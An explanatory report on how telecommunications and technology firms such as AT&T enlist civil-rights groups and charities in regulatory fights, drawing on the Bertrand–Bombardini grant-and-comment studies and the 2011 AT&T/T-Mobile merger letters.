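# How technology firms have enlisted community and civil-rights groups in regulatory fights

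## The groups, the firms and the decisions they contest

For decades, US telecommunications and technology companies have sought public support from civil-rights organizations, minority business associations and local charities when a merger, rule, ballot measure or bill threatened their business. A company may give a group money, promise it something in a negotiation, or simply ask it to sign a letter. Enlistment here means obtaining such support in a regulatory matter, whether or not the group is sincere. A civil-rights organization that takes a telephone company's grant and then endorses its merger may have sold its endorsement, struck a good deal for its members, or thought the merger was a good idea.

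Enlistment is easy to confuse with ordinary philanthropy. In 2006 AT&T gave the National Urban League, a Black civil-rights organization with local affiliates across the country, $1.6 million to open five career academies for Black students and expand eleven others, according to *Why Aren't Civil Rights Groups Standing Up to the Telecom Giants?*, a 2013 investigation in The Nation. A grant for schooling does not commit the recipient to a view on telephone regulation. The League later backed an AT&T petition to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, but an outsider cannot tell from the grant alone whether the two are connected.

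In coalition lobbying, organizations with a common interest openly work together. In November 2024 the trade associations of the wireless and broadband industries filed joint comments on robocalls with three consumer and privacy groups, and the cover of EPIC's *Reply Comments* (2024) lists all five organizations.

A front group is an organization that a hidden interest creates or controls. Working Families for Wal-Mart presented itself as a grassroots group, but Wal-Mart started and funded it, according to the courseware publisher Lumen Learning. An established organization that takes corporate money is different. PR Watch's *Attack of the Living Front Groups* gives the example of tobacco companies funding the Jaycees and 4-H clubs. Groups that trade on their reputations in this way may be naive or opportunistic, but that does not make them fronts. The distinction also matters for the coalition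 that OpenAI has funded.

*Astroturf Lobbying*, a scholarly reference entry, defines astroturf as mass participation mobilized for a patron who usually stays hidden. The best-known telecom case dates from 2017, when the FCC was repealing net neutrality, the rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. Broadband for America, an industry coalition, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake public comments, according to Axios's *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover", according to internal documents that Fortune (2021) described. New York's attorney general found that contractors had invented the supporters, but found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. A firm that enlists a community or civil-rights group,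 by contrast, wants a real organization whose name officials already know.

### The organizations and their money

The most prominent of these groups are civil-rights membership organizations such as the NAACP and the League of United Latin American Citizens (LULAC). Their members belong to local branches or councils, national officers and boards set policy, and funding comes from dues, donations, grants and event sponsorships. AT&T sponsored LULAC's legislative conference and also held a seat on its Corporate Alliance, which helped guide the organization's programming, The Nation reported. Leaders of civil-rights organizations also sit on one another's boards. An FCC filing by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2024), a federation, lists a board that includes the heads of the National Urban League, the Latino organization UnidosUS and large labor unions.

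Minority business groups, such as U.S. Black Chambers, Inc., are chambers of commerce and associations for minority-owned companies. Their members pay dues, but large corporations often pay much more as sponsors. In California, the Hispanic Chamber of Commerce had received $30,000 a year from AT&T since 2006, according to TURN, a group that represents utility customers.

An intermediary group drafts filings on technical questions and gathers other groups' signatures. The model for this role is the Minority Media and Telecommunications Council (MMTC), now the Multicultural Media, Telecom and Internet Council, whose part in the net neutrality fights made it the most criticized organization in the field. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, traced its finances in 2013. MMTC began as one lawyer's largely volunteer effort, then earned fees for helping broadcasters sell stations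 to minority buyers, and later added an annual fundraising luncheon. In 2011 it took in just under $2 million, of which $1.7 million came from companies, lobbyists, lawyers and religious broadcasters with interests before the FCC. Its officers included communications lawyers with clients of their own, though its founder, David Honig, said that three of them had recused themselves from a vote on a merger that affected those clients.

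Local charities have no policy staff and usually no view on telecom law, but they matter in regulatory fights because legislators know them. Politicians help found them, sit on their boards and attend their golf tournaments.

Both the companies and the groups had reasons to want corporate donations. In 1972 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission led a discrimination case against AT&T, and the settlement required the company to pay millions in back wages and set up affirmative action programs. According to The Nation, the hiring that followed turned critics of the company into partners. Foundations gave little to minority groups. Latinos made up well over a tenth of the population, but programs for them received 1 percent of foundations' money directly, according to a count that Hispanics in Philanthropy published in 2011. Advocates of fairer philanthropy therefore pressed corporations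 to give more to minority organizations, and they did. Between 2006 and 2012 Comcast made 218 grants, worth nearly $4.2 million, to the Urban League and its affiliates, and the Verizon Foundation gave the NAACP and its branches $2.82 million, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2014). The magazine's Rick Cohen recalled a corporate funder telling him off the record that his company gave to Black and Latino groups to keep them as allies and make them less likely to become critics.

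One funder's aside cannot show how common that motive is. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, tried to measure it by matching grants from the foundations of large US companies with the committee seats of members of Congress. When a member's committees covered more of the issues on which a company lobbied, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. The company's political action committee (PAC), which donates to candidates, gave the member more as well. The economists assumed that PAC money is wholly political. They then divided the responsiveness of charitable giving (an elasticity of 0.040, meaning that 1 percent more issues went with 0.04 percent more giving) by that of PAC giving (0.637):

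0.040 / 0.637 ≈ 6.3 percent

On that estimate, about $1.13 billion of corporate charity in 2014 was political, roughly two and a half times what PACs gave candidates in a year. The figure depends on the strong assumption that a committee seat raises the value of charitable and PAC money equally. If a seat raises the value of PAC money twice as much as it raises the value of charitable money, the political share of corporate charity doubles to 12.6 percent, though most corporate giving would still have some other motive. The study also concerns gifts that please a legislator, which are not quite the same as gifts that win a charity's own endorsement.

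### Where the fights happen

**Merger review.** Companies that hold FCC licenses need the Commission's approval to merge, on top of antitrust review. The Congressional Research Service compared the two reviews in *Merger Review Authority of the Federal Communications Commission* (2009). Under antitrust law, the government must persuade a court that a merger would substantially reduce competition. Under sections 214(a) and 310(d) of the Communications Act, the companies must persuade the FCC that the license transfer serves the public interest. The Commission weighs likely harms against claimed benefits, and the likelier the harm, the larger and more certain the benefits must be. A benefit counts only if it would probably not happen without the merger, is supported by evidence and reaches consumers. The Commission also considers aims such as faster deployment of advanced services and a diversity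 of license holders. When it finds harm, it usually negotiates conditions with the companies instead of sending the deal to a hearing.

A group's letter can bear directly on the FCC's test for approving a merger. Merging companies cannot win approval by giving to charity, as the telecom-policy blog Wetmachine points out, because the FCC counts only benefits within its own jurisdiction. Cheap broadband for families whose children receive subsidized school meals does qualify, and an anti-poverty or civil-rights organization is well placed to say whether such an offer would help. Critics such as the American Action Forum, in *FCC Merger Review in the Spotlight*, complain that the standard is so loose that the agency can attach almost any condition. That looseness also lets groups ask for conditions of their own.

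**Rulemaking.** An agency that wants to make or repeal a rule publishes its proposal, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it decides. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, calls the alarm over fake comments "over-wrought" because it misunderstands this process. Comments are not votes, and a single credible filing can matter more than a million form letters, particularly if it answers an objection that could lead a court to strike down the rule. The FCC chairman faced that problem in 2013, when he wanted to relax the ban on one company owning both a newspaper and a broadcast station in a large market. Courts had thrown out two earlier attempts, partly out of concern for minority ownership of stations, so support from MMTC, which had long defended the ban, was very useful to him. Civil-rights groups also use the comment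 process to attack the agency. In December 2025, a coalition of them accused the FCC of "aiding and abetting" authoritarian conduct in its inquiry into television networks and their local affiliates (Dreid, 2025, *Civil Rights Orgs. Side-Eye Probe Of Affiliate-Network Ties*).

**Ballot measures.** In states such as California, voters decide on proposed laws directly. They receive many advertisements and have little time, and few will read a long measure such as Proposition 22, which concerned the employment status of app-based drivers in 2020. Seeing the name of an organization they trust can help them decide without reading the measure.

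Lawmakers care about constituents and about how a vote will look. In 2012 California considered SB 1161, which exempted internet-based telephone service from some basic regulation and took power away from the state's utilities commission. AT&T spent $1.9 million in nine months lobbying the legislature and the commission. The Hispanic Chamber of Commerce, the state conference of the NAACP and the Asian Business Association all spoke for the bill. Their support made it harder to describe as an attack on poor and minority customers. TURN gathered sixty-five organizations against the bill, none of them paid for that work, but still lost.

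### Three explanations for a group's support

Critics say the groups were paid. The groups tend to answer that they bargained for something their members wanted, or that they already agreed with the company. These three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The group had no position, or the opposite one, until the money came. Its letter repeats the firm's wording. Similar groups without grants stay silent. | The group opposes the same donor when their interests diverge. |
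| Bargain | A written agreement, such as a memorandum of understanding (MOU), sets hiring or supplier targets. Support follows the signing. The group later checks whether the firm delivered. | The firm promised only what it already planned, or nobody enforces the promise. |
| Prior agreement | The group held the view before the firm gave or asked. Groups without the firm's money hold it too. | The view shifts when the donor's interests shift. |

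Some evidence suggests that the groups act independently of the firms. The Asian American Justice Center received money from AT&T and supported its 2012 petition to move telephone service onto internet-based networks, but in 2013 it also pressed the FCC to protect minority-owned broadcasters in spectrum auctions, a concern AT&T did not share. That August, the NAACP and the National Urban League helped win a cap on what telephone companies could charge for interstate calls from prison.

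In 2011, critics said that AT&T's grants had bought the NAACP's support for the company's purchase of T-Mobile. In Jamilah King's *The Debate Over Civil Rights Groups, Labor Support For AT&T Heats Up* (2011), the NAACP's policy director, Hilary Shelton, responded that the organization had sued Wachovia, one of its own donors, in 2009. He also said that the communications workers' union, not AT&T, had first approached the NAACP about the merger, and that AT&T had committed to extending union protections to T-Mobile's workers. In substance, this was a bargain reached through a labor ally. The Wachovia suit shows that the NAACP would fight a donor it accused of discriminating against Black people, but a donor's view might count for more on a merger, a technical matter on which most members have no settled opinion.

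The explanations are also hard to separate because companies choose whom to fund. A firm that gives to groups already inclined to agree with it will produce the same pattern of grants and friendly letters as a firm that buys opinions. Timing may not help either. Andrew Schwartzman, a public-interest lawyer on MMTC's board, told the Center for Public Integrity that he saw its corporate donations as "something longstanding" and not a sudden transaction, and a relationship of that kind involves no suspicious payment the week before a letter. If Cohen's funder was right, corporate money also prevents some criticism from being written, which is even harder to detect because no docket records it.

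### What the disclosure rules reveal

No single US filing shows both that a company paid a group and that the group then spoke up for it. Researchers have to piece together the link from disclosures required for other purposes.

Most US nonprofits file an annual return, Form 990, and list large donors on its Schedule B, generally those who gave $5,000 or more. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), the public may see donors' names if the filer is a private foundation, but not if it is a public charity, as most civil-rights organizations are. Chambers of commerce and advocacy nonprofits that are not charities no longer have to give the IRS the names. Payments for services do not count as contributions, so a broker's or consultant's fee does not appear on the schedule. The public can see grants from corporate foundations, which must list them. A company that gives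 directly from its own accounts need not publish anything, which is why The Nation could not establish whether AT&T had given to the National Action Network, Al Sharpton's organization.

The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act requires reports from people paid to contact officials for a client. It does not count written comments filed in a public proceeding, answers to a Federal Register notice or testimony to Congress as lobbying contacts, and these are the main ways groups give their support. When a coalition hires a lobbyist, the law treats the coalition as the client, not its members. Companies must separately report some gifts tied to officials, but they do not always comply. The Sunlight Foundation found that the foundations of three large banks had given to a Washington State housing charity that Senator Patty Murray helped to establish, and that only JPMorgan Chase had reported its gifts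 to the Senate.

Campaign finance rules for ballot measures are stricter. In California, advertisements must name the committee behind them and its three largest funders of $50,000 or more, according to *Advertisement Disclosures* (2024), part of a manual from the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state regulator. A committee that pays an individual $5,000 or more to appear in an advertisement must also file a report on the payment, according to the FPPC's *Additional Reports* (2020). This requirement does not cover a consulting contract with an endorsing group's leader or a grant from the sponsoring company to the group itself.

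In 2011 people who lobbied the FCC did not have to disclose whose interests they represented. The agency's notice on its *Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2011) proposed to require this and asked whether the requirement should extend to nonprofits. Three years later the FCC had still not adopted the rule, and a staff report recommended it again. Free Press and Public Knowledge, advocacy groups that usually oppose the telephone and cable companies, told Multichannel News that they liked the idea (*FCC Proposes Comment-Disclosure Regime*). More than two dozen mostly free-market organizations objected in the R Street Institute's *Letter to FCC on process reform* (2014) that officials should judge arguments on their merits, and that publishing donors' names would expose them to harassment. Black Agenda Report, a left-wing opinion site hostile to the established civil-rights organizations,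 said the NAACP, the National Urban League, LULAC and MMTC were also among the proposal's opponents.

Anyone can compare the grants that corporate foundations list on their public tax returns with the public comments that the recipients file with federal agencies.

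## Whether corporate grants are followed by supportive comments

In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues compared grants from large US companies' foundations with comments on federal rules between 2003 and 2016. They found that a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as a company shortly after the company's foundation gave it money. Its comments were then slightly more similar to the company's, and agencies paid more attention to companies whose recent grantees had also commented. This is the best statistical evidence on whether grants lead to public support, but it cannot fully rule out that companies fund groups that already agree with them.

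### Matching grants to comments

The economists started with the 1,397 companies that appeared in the Fortune 500 or the S&P 500 between 1995 and 2016, and found foundations for 532 of them by matching names. The foundations' tax returns give each recipient's name, city and state but no identification number, so they matched recipients to the IRS's master list of nonprofits by name and place.

The comments came from the website where most federal agencies collect them. A machine-learning program picked out 981,232 that seemed to come from organizations, and the team linked these to the companies and their grantees. That left 892 companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had commented at least once. The median company commented on five rules in the whole period and the median nonprofit on one, while Boeing commented on 1,174.

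For about 10 percent of the average company's comments, a nonprofit the company had recently funded also commented on the same rule. Some overlap would occur even if grants had no influence. A drug company, for example, gives to health charities, and both follow health rules.

### Commenting on the same rules

In the main test, the economists look at every possible pairing of a company and a nonprofit in each year, more than 122 million combinations. For each one, they check whether the two commented on the same rule that year and whether the company's foundation gave the nonprofit money that year or the year before. The two commented on the same rule in 0.175 percent of the combinations. The estimated effect of a recent grant depends heavily on which factors the economists hold constant.

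| What the comparison holds constant | Increase after a recent grant (percentage points) | Increase relative to the 0.175 percent average |
|---|---|---|
| The year | 1.167 | 667 percent |
| The year, and how active each company and each nonprofit generally is | 0.727 | 415 percent |
| The year and the pair, so that each pair is compared with itself over time | 0.133 | 76 percent |
| The pair, and how active the company and the nonprofit each were in that year | 0.080 | 46 percent |

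In the third comparison, which the economists prefer, they check whether a given nonprofit and company comment on more of the same rules just after a grant than in other years. A lasting common interest cannot explain that difference. Nearly nine-tenths of the raw gap disappears in this comparison, which shows how much of the overlap comes from companies' choice of whom to fund.

The 76 percent that most accounts of the study quote comes from this comparison:

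0.133 / 0.175 ≈ 0.76

When a company has recently given a nonprofit a grant, the chance that both comment on the same rule in a given year rises from 0.175 percent to 0.308 percent. For every 750 company-nonprofit pairs with a recent grant, that is about one additional pair commenting on the same rule that year.

Even the 76 percent overstates the effect of a grant on the groups that companies fund, because it is measured against 0.175 percent, the average for all possible pairs, most of which have nothing to do with each other. Pairs with a recent grant comment on the same rule about 1.3 percent of the time (0.175 plus 1.167). If the grant accounts for 0.133 points of that, their rate without it would be about 1.2 percent, and the increase is roughly 11 percent. In a summary also titled *Hall of Mirrors*, Raymond Fisman, one of the economists, describes the 76 percent as an increase over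 the same pair's other years. The 0.133 points do come from comparing those years, but the percentage uses the much lower average for all pairs as its base.

The timing of the grants offers a further check. If shared interests explained everything, a grant made the year after a comment should be as strongly associated with shared rules as a grant made the year before. In the working paper that Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018) circulated under the same title, later grants did predict shared rules when the economists compared different pairs with each other. When they compared each pair with itself over time, only earlier grants did. The published version reports the same pattern under its strictest controls. It also follows pairs for five years on either side of a first grant, leaving out those with a second grant soon after, and finds a sharp rise in shared rules after the first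 grant. These results also count against the idea that companies give grants to reward groups for earlier comments.

The economists found a stronger link on rules that drew many comments and in industries that a few firms dominate, where companies had more to gain. Companies used the practice less under Republican administrations, and agencies with Republican appointees responded to it less. The economists suggest that such appointees may care less about interests outside business, which would make a nonprofit ally less useful to a company.

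### Similar wording

Two organizations can comment on the same rule and disagree, so the economists also measured how alike the comments were. They used latent semantic analysis, a standard technique that compares the words in documents and ignores their order. A program first counts how often each word appears in each comment. It then gives more weight to words that distinguish some comments from others. In the 2018 version, the weight of a word in a comment was

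w = f × ln(D / d)

where f is the number of times the word appears in that comment, D is the number of documents on the rule and d is the number that contain the word. Each use of a word found in half the documents counts for ln 2, or about 0.69. Each use of a word found in a quarter of them counts for ln 4, or about 1.39.

The program then compresses these weights into fewer dimensions, so that words that tend to occur together, such as "mortgage" and "loan", count as related. Each comment becomes a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. The similarity of two comments is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they use the same mix of words and near 0 if they have little in common.

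Across 168,347 pairs of comments on the same rule, those of a company and its recent grantee were more alike than other pairs by 4.7 percent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely values spread. When the economists compared each pair with itself over time, the figure was 6.1 percent. When they held the subject roughly constant, by comparing only comments to the same agency from the same kinds of company and nonprofit, it was 3.2 percent. These differences are small. If similarity follows a bell curve, even the largest would move a typical pair only from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The 6.1 and 3.2 percent estimates are also imprecise and meet only the loosest conventional test of statistical significance.

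Comments with similar wording could still take opposite positions. To check, the economists scored each comment by its share of negative words, using a list designed for financial documents, and compared the scores of companies and grantees. Recent grantees were about as far from their donors in tone as other nonprofits were, so they were unlikely to be using the donor's vocabulary to argue against it. The evidence that grants bring a group's position closer to the donor's therefore rests on word choice rather than tone.

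Bank of America and the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that works for better access to credit for communities of color, illustrate the pattern and why it is hard to interpret. The bank gave the institute $150,000 in 2010. In 2011 both commented on a proposal to make mortgage lenders keep 5 percent of the risk on their loans, except on the safest mortgages. They objected that the exemption required too large a down payment and would shut out deserving borrowers. The final rule defined safe mortgages more broadly.

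Asked about the resemblance for Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier*, Greenlining's chief executive, Debra Gore-Mann, said the institute treats a bank comment that resembles its own recommendations as a sign that its advocacy has worked. She denied that funding had ever influenced its positions. Her explanation is plausible, since groups like Greenlining meet with banks to change what banks do. A similarity score can't show whether the institute persuaded the bank or the bank persuaded the institute.

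### The agency's response

When an agency issues a final rule, it also publishes an explanation that discusses the comments it received. The economists compared companies' comments with this explanation rather than with the legal text, because the legal text is terse and technical and may change only a single word of an existing regulation.

When a company's recent grantee had also commented on a rule, the agency's explanation of the rule was closer to that company's comment than to other companies' comments, by 16 percent of a standard deviation. Agencies that normally name commenters also cited companies with such grantees 33 percent more often. In the 2018 version of the study, which included agencies that rarely name anyone, the effect on citations was much smaller and not always statistically significant.

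One of the paper's examples concerns the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' speculation with their own money. Wells Fargo complained that the draft would require it to justify its trades one by one. The agency noted that "a number of commenters" had raised this objection and changed a phrase in the rule. The Black Economic Council, a recent Wells Fargo grantee, had also complained that the rule was too complex.

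The economists claim only that companies in this position get more of the regulator's attention. An agency may discuss a company's argument at length in order to reject it, and a method that ignores word order cannot distinguish a rejection from a concession. The attention may also have a cause other than the grantee's comment, since a company that cares a great deal about a rule is likely to fund allies, write a longer comment and send lobbyists to the agency. Controlling for spending on lobbying the same agency did not change the published result, though the lobbying reports do not show which rule the lobbyists discussed. In the 2018 version, controlling for the length of the company's own comment reduced the estimate by about a third.

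### Influence or prior agreement

Bertrand and colleagues describe two ways in which grants could produce these patterns. In the "comments-for-sale" account, nonprofits change what they tell regulators in return for money. In the "comments facilitation" account, a company looks for nonprofits that already share its view of a coming rule and gives them the means to say so. These accounts match the explanations that civil-rights groups support technology firms because they are paid or because they already agree with them.

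The design deals well with the simplest form of prior agreement, a lasting affinity between a company and a nonprofit, because that cannot explain a change that follows a grant. The strictest comparison also rules out the effect of a year in which the nonprofit was unusually active on every subject. Companies could still be giving to nonprofits that already agree with them on a particular rule, at the moment they need that agreement. The economists think it unlikely that companies can target their grants so precisely. They point out that a grantee's comment resembles its donor's more closely after a grant than at other times, even within a fairly narrow set of topics.

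The paper's description of corporate lobbying makes precise targeting more plausible. Large companies employ specialists who follow agencies every day and call on allies when they expect a rule, and proposals can take years to become final. Such a company could learn which groups agree with it and fund them in time to comment. Such funding would produce the sharp rise after a first grant, the absence of any effect from later grants and the somewhat closer wording, even if no group had changed its mind. Telling the two accounts apart would require evidence of what a group thought about a rule before it received money, and few groups publish a view on a rule before an agency proposes it.

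The distinction may matter less to regulators. In the facilitation account, every comment is sincere, but the company has paid for only one side to speak, so an agency unaware of the grants will overestimate support for that side's view. Fisman opposes banning such grants because intent is hard to prove and a company's ability to assemble a broad coalition may be useful information for regulators. He wants agencies to know about the financial ties behind the comments they receive. Christopher Marquis, a management scholar at Cambridge who was not an author, went further in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, saying the analysis suggests that the nonprofits are not independent. The estimates do not establish that, since an independent group can accept money to say what it already believes.

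Grants might also keep critics quiet, as the funder who spoke to Rick Cohen suggested. The 2018 version tests this. If companies were buying silence, a grant should increase commenting least in the areas where a nonprofit usually comments, since its criticism would hurt there. The link between grants and comments was instead strongest in those areas. The economists call this suggestive evidence against bought silence, because there are no data on the comments that groups decided not to write.

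Documents and admissions sometimes show a motive that statistics cannot. The utility Florida Power and Light gave the NAACP's Florida conference $225,000. It doubled its donations in 2014 while pressing the state to weaken energy-efficiency goals. According to a New York Times account that Bertrand and colleagues cite, the conference filed comments copied from the company's lobbying materials. Regulators cited the comments in a decision that cut the goals by 90 percent. The conference's director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities. In St. Louis, Peabody Coal stopped funding the local NAACP branch after it criticized coal before the Environmental Protection Agency. "We only give money to our friends," the company said, according to the NAACP's national office, which warned its branches about energy companies' methods in 2019.

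These cases show that payment for support does happen and that some civil-rights groups have felt pressured. But they became public because something had gone wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens among the thousands of ordinary grants in the data.

### Charitable giving as untaxed lobbying

The companion study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, takes another approach to the problem of prior agreement. A company may give in a district because it has employees there, and the district's representative may sit on relevant committees for the same reason. So besides tracking changes in committee seats, Bertrand and colleagues looked at what happened when a less influential newcomer replaced a departing House member. Corporate foundations gave less to charities in the district around the departure and more as the successor gained seniority, though the charities' work had presumably not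 become less valuable when giving fell. Donations from the companies' PACs followed the same pattern, but the proportional drop was about six times as large.

The economists also used the outside positions, mostly board seats, that members of Congress must disclose. A nonprofit with a member of Congress in such a position received grants from about five more corporate foundations than one without, and the gap barely narrowed after controlling for the nonprofits' size, location and field. Members may join the boards of charities that are already prominent, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the departures.

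Corporate giving responded to committee seats most in education, human services and public-benefit work, and hardly at all in health or the environment. The schooling and job programs of organizations such as the Urban League fall under education. The economists estimate that 6.3 percent of corporate charity is political, or as much as 15.9 percent under other statistical assumptions.

Companies cannot deduct lobbying expenses or campaign contributions from their taxable income, but they can deduct gifts to charity. Active US corporations gave $23 billion to charity in 2019. Chicago Booth reports an estimate by Lisa De Simone of the University of Texas that the deductions would be worth almost $5 billion at a tax rate of 21 percent. If 6.3 percent of the giving was political, taxpayers contributed roughly $300 million to the political share.

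### Gifts, groups and agencies outside the data

Both studies cover only grants from corporate foundations, not companies' direct gifts. In 2014 foundations accounted for about $5.5 billion of the $17.8 billion that US corporations gave to charity, so the studies leave out more than two-thirds of corporate giving. They also omit event sponsorships and consulting fees, which matter a great deal to civil-rights organizations. A company that wanted to hide a political gift would have good reason to use one of these routes, so the economists think their studies probably understate the practice.

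The results also cover nonprofits of every kind, and the economists give no separate estimate for civil-rights organizations. The most active commenter among the grantees was the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group. The economists matched grants to charities, which probably leaves out most minority chambers of commerce. Research and policy groups commented more than other nonprofits, but a grant seemed to change their behavior less. The statistical support for that difference is weak. If it holds for civil-rights organizations with a policy staff, the average would overstate the effect of a grant on them, and perhaps understate it for a local charity with no view of its own on the rule.

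The agencies that appear most often in the data regulate the environment, aviation, medicine and health insurance. The FCC collects comments through its own system and is absent from the list of agencies in the 2018 version. The estimates therefore exclude the letters that the economists cite as an example, which AT&T's grantees sent to the FCC during the T-Mobile merger.

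## Letters from grant recipients in the AT&T and T-Mobile merger

On March 20, 2011, AT&T, the second-largest wireless carrier in the United States, agreed to buy T-Mobile USA, the fourth-largest, from Deutsche Telekom for $39 billion. If the deal failed, AT&T would owe Deutsche Telekom $3 billion in cash, plus roaming rights and spectrum (radio frequencies) valued at another $3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Proposed AT&T/T-Mobile Merger*. AT&T told the FCC that the purchase would let it extend LTE, then the newest kind of mobile broadband, from 80 percent of Americans to 97 percent, or about 55 million more people. Much of AT&T's case depended on that promise, which would not be a reason to approve the merger if AT&T was going to extend LTE anyway.

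The Commission invited public comments on April 28. By the end of June, the deal had endorsements from the NAACP, a homeless shelter in Louisiana and a girls' program in Virginia with one employee, all of which had received money from AT&T.

### How AT&T asked

The Benton Institute's *AT&T gave cash to merger backers* reproduces part of the June 10 Politico story that exposed the campaign. Politico's reporter, Eliza Krigman, found that AT&T's employees and consultants had visited groups, telephoned them and held luncheons. She interviewed about a dozen supporters, and the vast majority said they had decided to make a statement after AT&T contacted them in one of these ways. AT&T concentrated on labor unions, environmentalists and minority groups, whose support might make Democrats in Washington hesitate to attack the deal.

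Politico later found that AT&T had sent many groups "advocacy kits" of sample letters and talking points, according to Stop the Cap!'s *AT&T Lobbyist Talks Up Dollar-a-Holler Advocacy*, a post on a consumer-campaign blog. King (2011), in *Civil Rights Groups and Telecom Watchdogs Split On Mobile Merger*, quoted an email in which ColorOfChange, an online civil-rights group that opposed the deal, pointed out that letters from the National Urban League and Al Sharpton's National Action Network shared several sentences and one whole paragraph. The two groups evidently worked from a common draft, though either may have agreed with all of it.

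Jim Cicconi, AT&T's chief lobbyist, also chaired its foundation, which gave away $62 million in 2009. He told Politico that encouraging such groups to speak up was "entirely natural" and that the merger's opponents were doing the same with less success. The letters were part of a much larger effort. AT&T had 99 lobbyists and spent $11.7 million on lobbying in the first half of 2011, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

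### The national organizations

| Group | Money from AT&T | Support for the merger | Reason the group gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACP | $1 million in 2009 | Letter to the FCC with 16 other organizations | Broadband for underserved areas, jobs, union protections |
| National Education Association (NEA), the largest teachers' union | $75,000 to its foundation in 2010 | Public statement in June 2011 | Wider access to high-speed wireless, good jobs |
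| GLAAD, which monitors how the media portray gay people | $50,000 | Letter to the FCC on May 31 | Faster service would help online advocacy |
| Columbia Urban League, South Carolina | $25,000 in 2009 | Letter to the FCC on May 27 | Mobile broadband for its members |

All four amounts come from Krigman's story, which took the last one from the AT&T Foundation's tax return. The New York Times later reported that the NAACP had received "at least" $1 million, according to the San Diego Reader's *Chicano Federation, Urban League lobby for AT&T*.

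The groups denied that the money had influenced them. William Barber, who led the NAACP in North Carolina, told Politico that "financial support does not determine our civil rights positions." Lilian Rodríguez López, whose Hispanic Federation wrote to the FCC with 14 other Latino groups, told King that it was disrespectful to assume that communities of color had been bought whenever they took a position on a business deal. She wanted critics to argue about jobs and broadband instead.

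The NEA's denial is easy to believe. Mike Antonucci, a frequent critic of the union, argued in *Why NEA supports AT&T/T-Mobile merger* (Joplin Independent, 2011) that the NEA, which had taken in $367 million the year before, was unlikely to risk its reputation for a $75,000 grant. Unions represented 58 percent of AT&T's employees and few of T-Mobile's, and the merger was likely to bring tens of thousands of workers under union contracts. Antonucci thought the grant hardly mattered, and suspected that the NEA also wanted AT&T's help, or at least its neutrality, in coming fights over teachers' bargaining rights.

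The Columbia Journalism Review's *AT&T Buys Nonprofit Support for its Anticompetitive Merger* (2011), though scathing about AT&T's campaign, noted that the Sierra Club and the National Black Farmers Association backed the deal without AT&T grants. The farmers' group said it wanted expanded service.

### The small charities

The Center for Public Integrity found at least two dozen charities that had received money from AT&T and then written to the FCC in favor of the merger. The largest grant it described was $50,000 to the Shreveport-Bossier Rescue Mission, a Louisiana shelter, five months before its director, the Rev. R. Henry Martin, wrote his letter. Martin acknowledged in the letter that it might seem "an out-of-place endorsement" but did not mention the grant. He told the Center that the grant and the letter were unconnected and that he thought the merger would be good for rural people.

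Other grants were small. Camp Diva, in Richmond, Virginia, received about $1,000 a year, which paid for two more girls to attend a five-week summer retreat. The AT&T official who handled donations to the camp briefed its only employee, Angela Patton, on the deal and asked whether she could be "of support." Patton then wrote to the FCC. She told the Center, "We are suffering right now and we need their support." A Boys & Girls Club in Mississippi had received $1,500 over two years. The volunteer who wrote on its behalf would not say how AT&T had approached the club, but said she would write only what she believed.

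Larry Collette, who ran a Michigan group for adults with special needs, wrote a letter at AT&T's request after the company had given about $2,000 in grants and some computer support. He resented the suggestion that he had been protecting his funding, but he also said "everything is a two-way street." The American Foundation for the Blind received $10,000 to $15,000 a year, but it also had a reason to write apart from the money, since AT&T sold phones that blind people could use. One of its vice presidents said the foundation would have written regardless of the money.

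Patton's account comes closest to the payment explanation. She described no threat, but the person who asked for her opinion also managed her grant. Bruce Oliver, who studies business ethics at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told the Center that such contact alone puts pressure on a charity, and he doubted that many of the letter writers could judge a wireless merger. The cigarette company Philip Morris had used the same tactic in the 1990s, when it asked arts groups that it funded to oppose smoking restrictions in New York City. Some of them contacted the City Council.

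The Center's investigation does not establish how many charities AT&T asked to write letters or how many refused. The company gave away $148 million in 2010, mostly in grants of less than $25,000, so the two dozen letter writers were probably a small share of its recipients.

### AT&T executives on the groups' boards

Stop the Cap! and the Benton Institute's *AT&T insiders may offer edge with outside groups* report that Politico also found AT&T executives on the boards of groups that had written to the FCC.

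| Executive | Job at AT&T | Position with the group | Date of the group's filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanya Lombard | Assistant vice president, public affairs | Board member, National Coalition on Black Civic Participation | May 25 |
| Jerry Fuentes | President, Arizona and New Mexico | Business adviser, National Hispanic Caucus of State Legislators | May 26 |
| Norelie Garcia | Associate vice president, federal affairs | Executive committee chair, National Puerto Rican Coalition | May 27 |
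| Barbara Winn | Director of external affairs, Sacramento area | Executive committee chair, Greater Sacramento Urban League | June 17 |
| Rayford Wilkins | Chief executive, diversified businesses | Trustee, National Urban League | June 20 |

Three of the five worked in public, federal or external affairs, the departments that deal with government and community groups. Fuentes sat on an advisory board whose full members paid $25,000 a year, so the seat probably carried less authority than the others.

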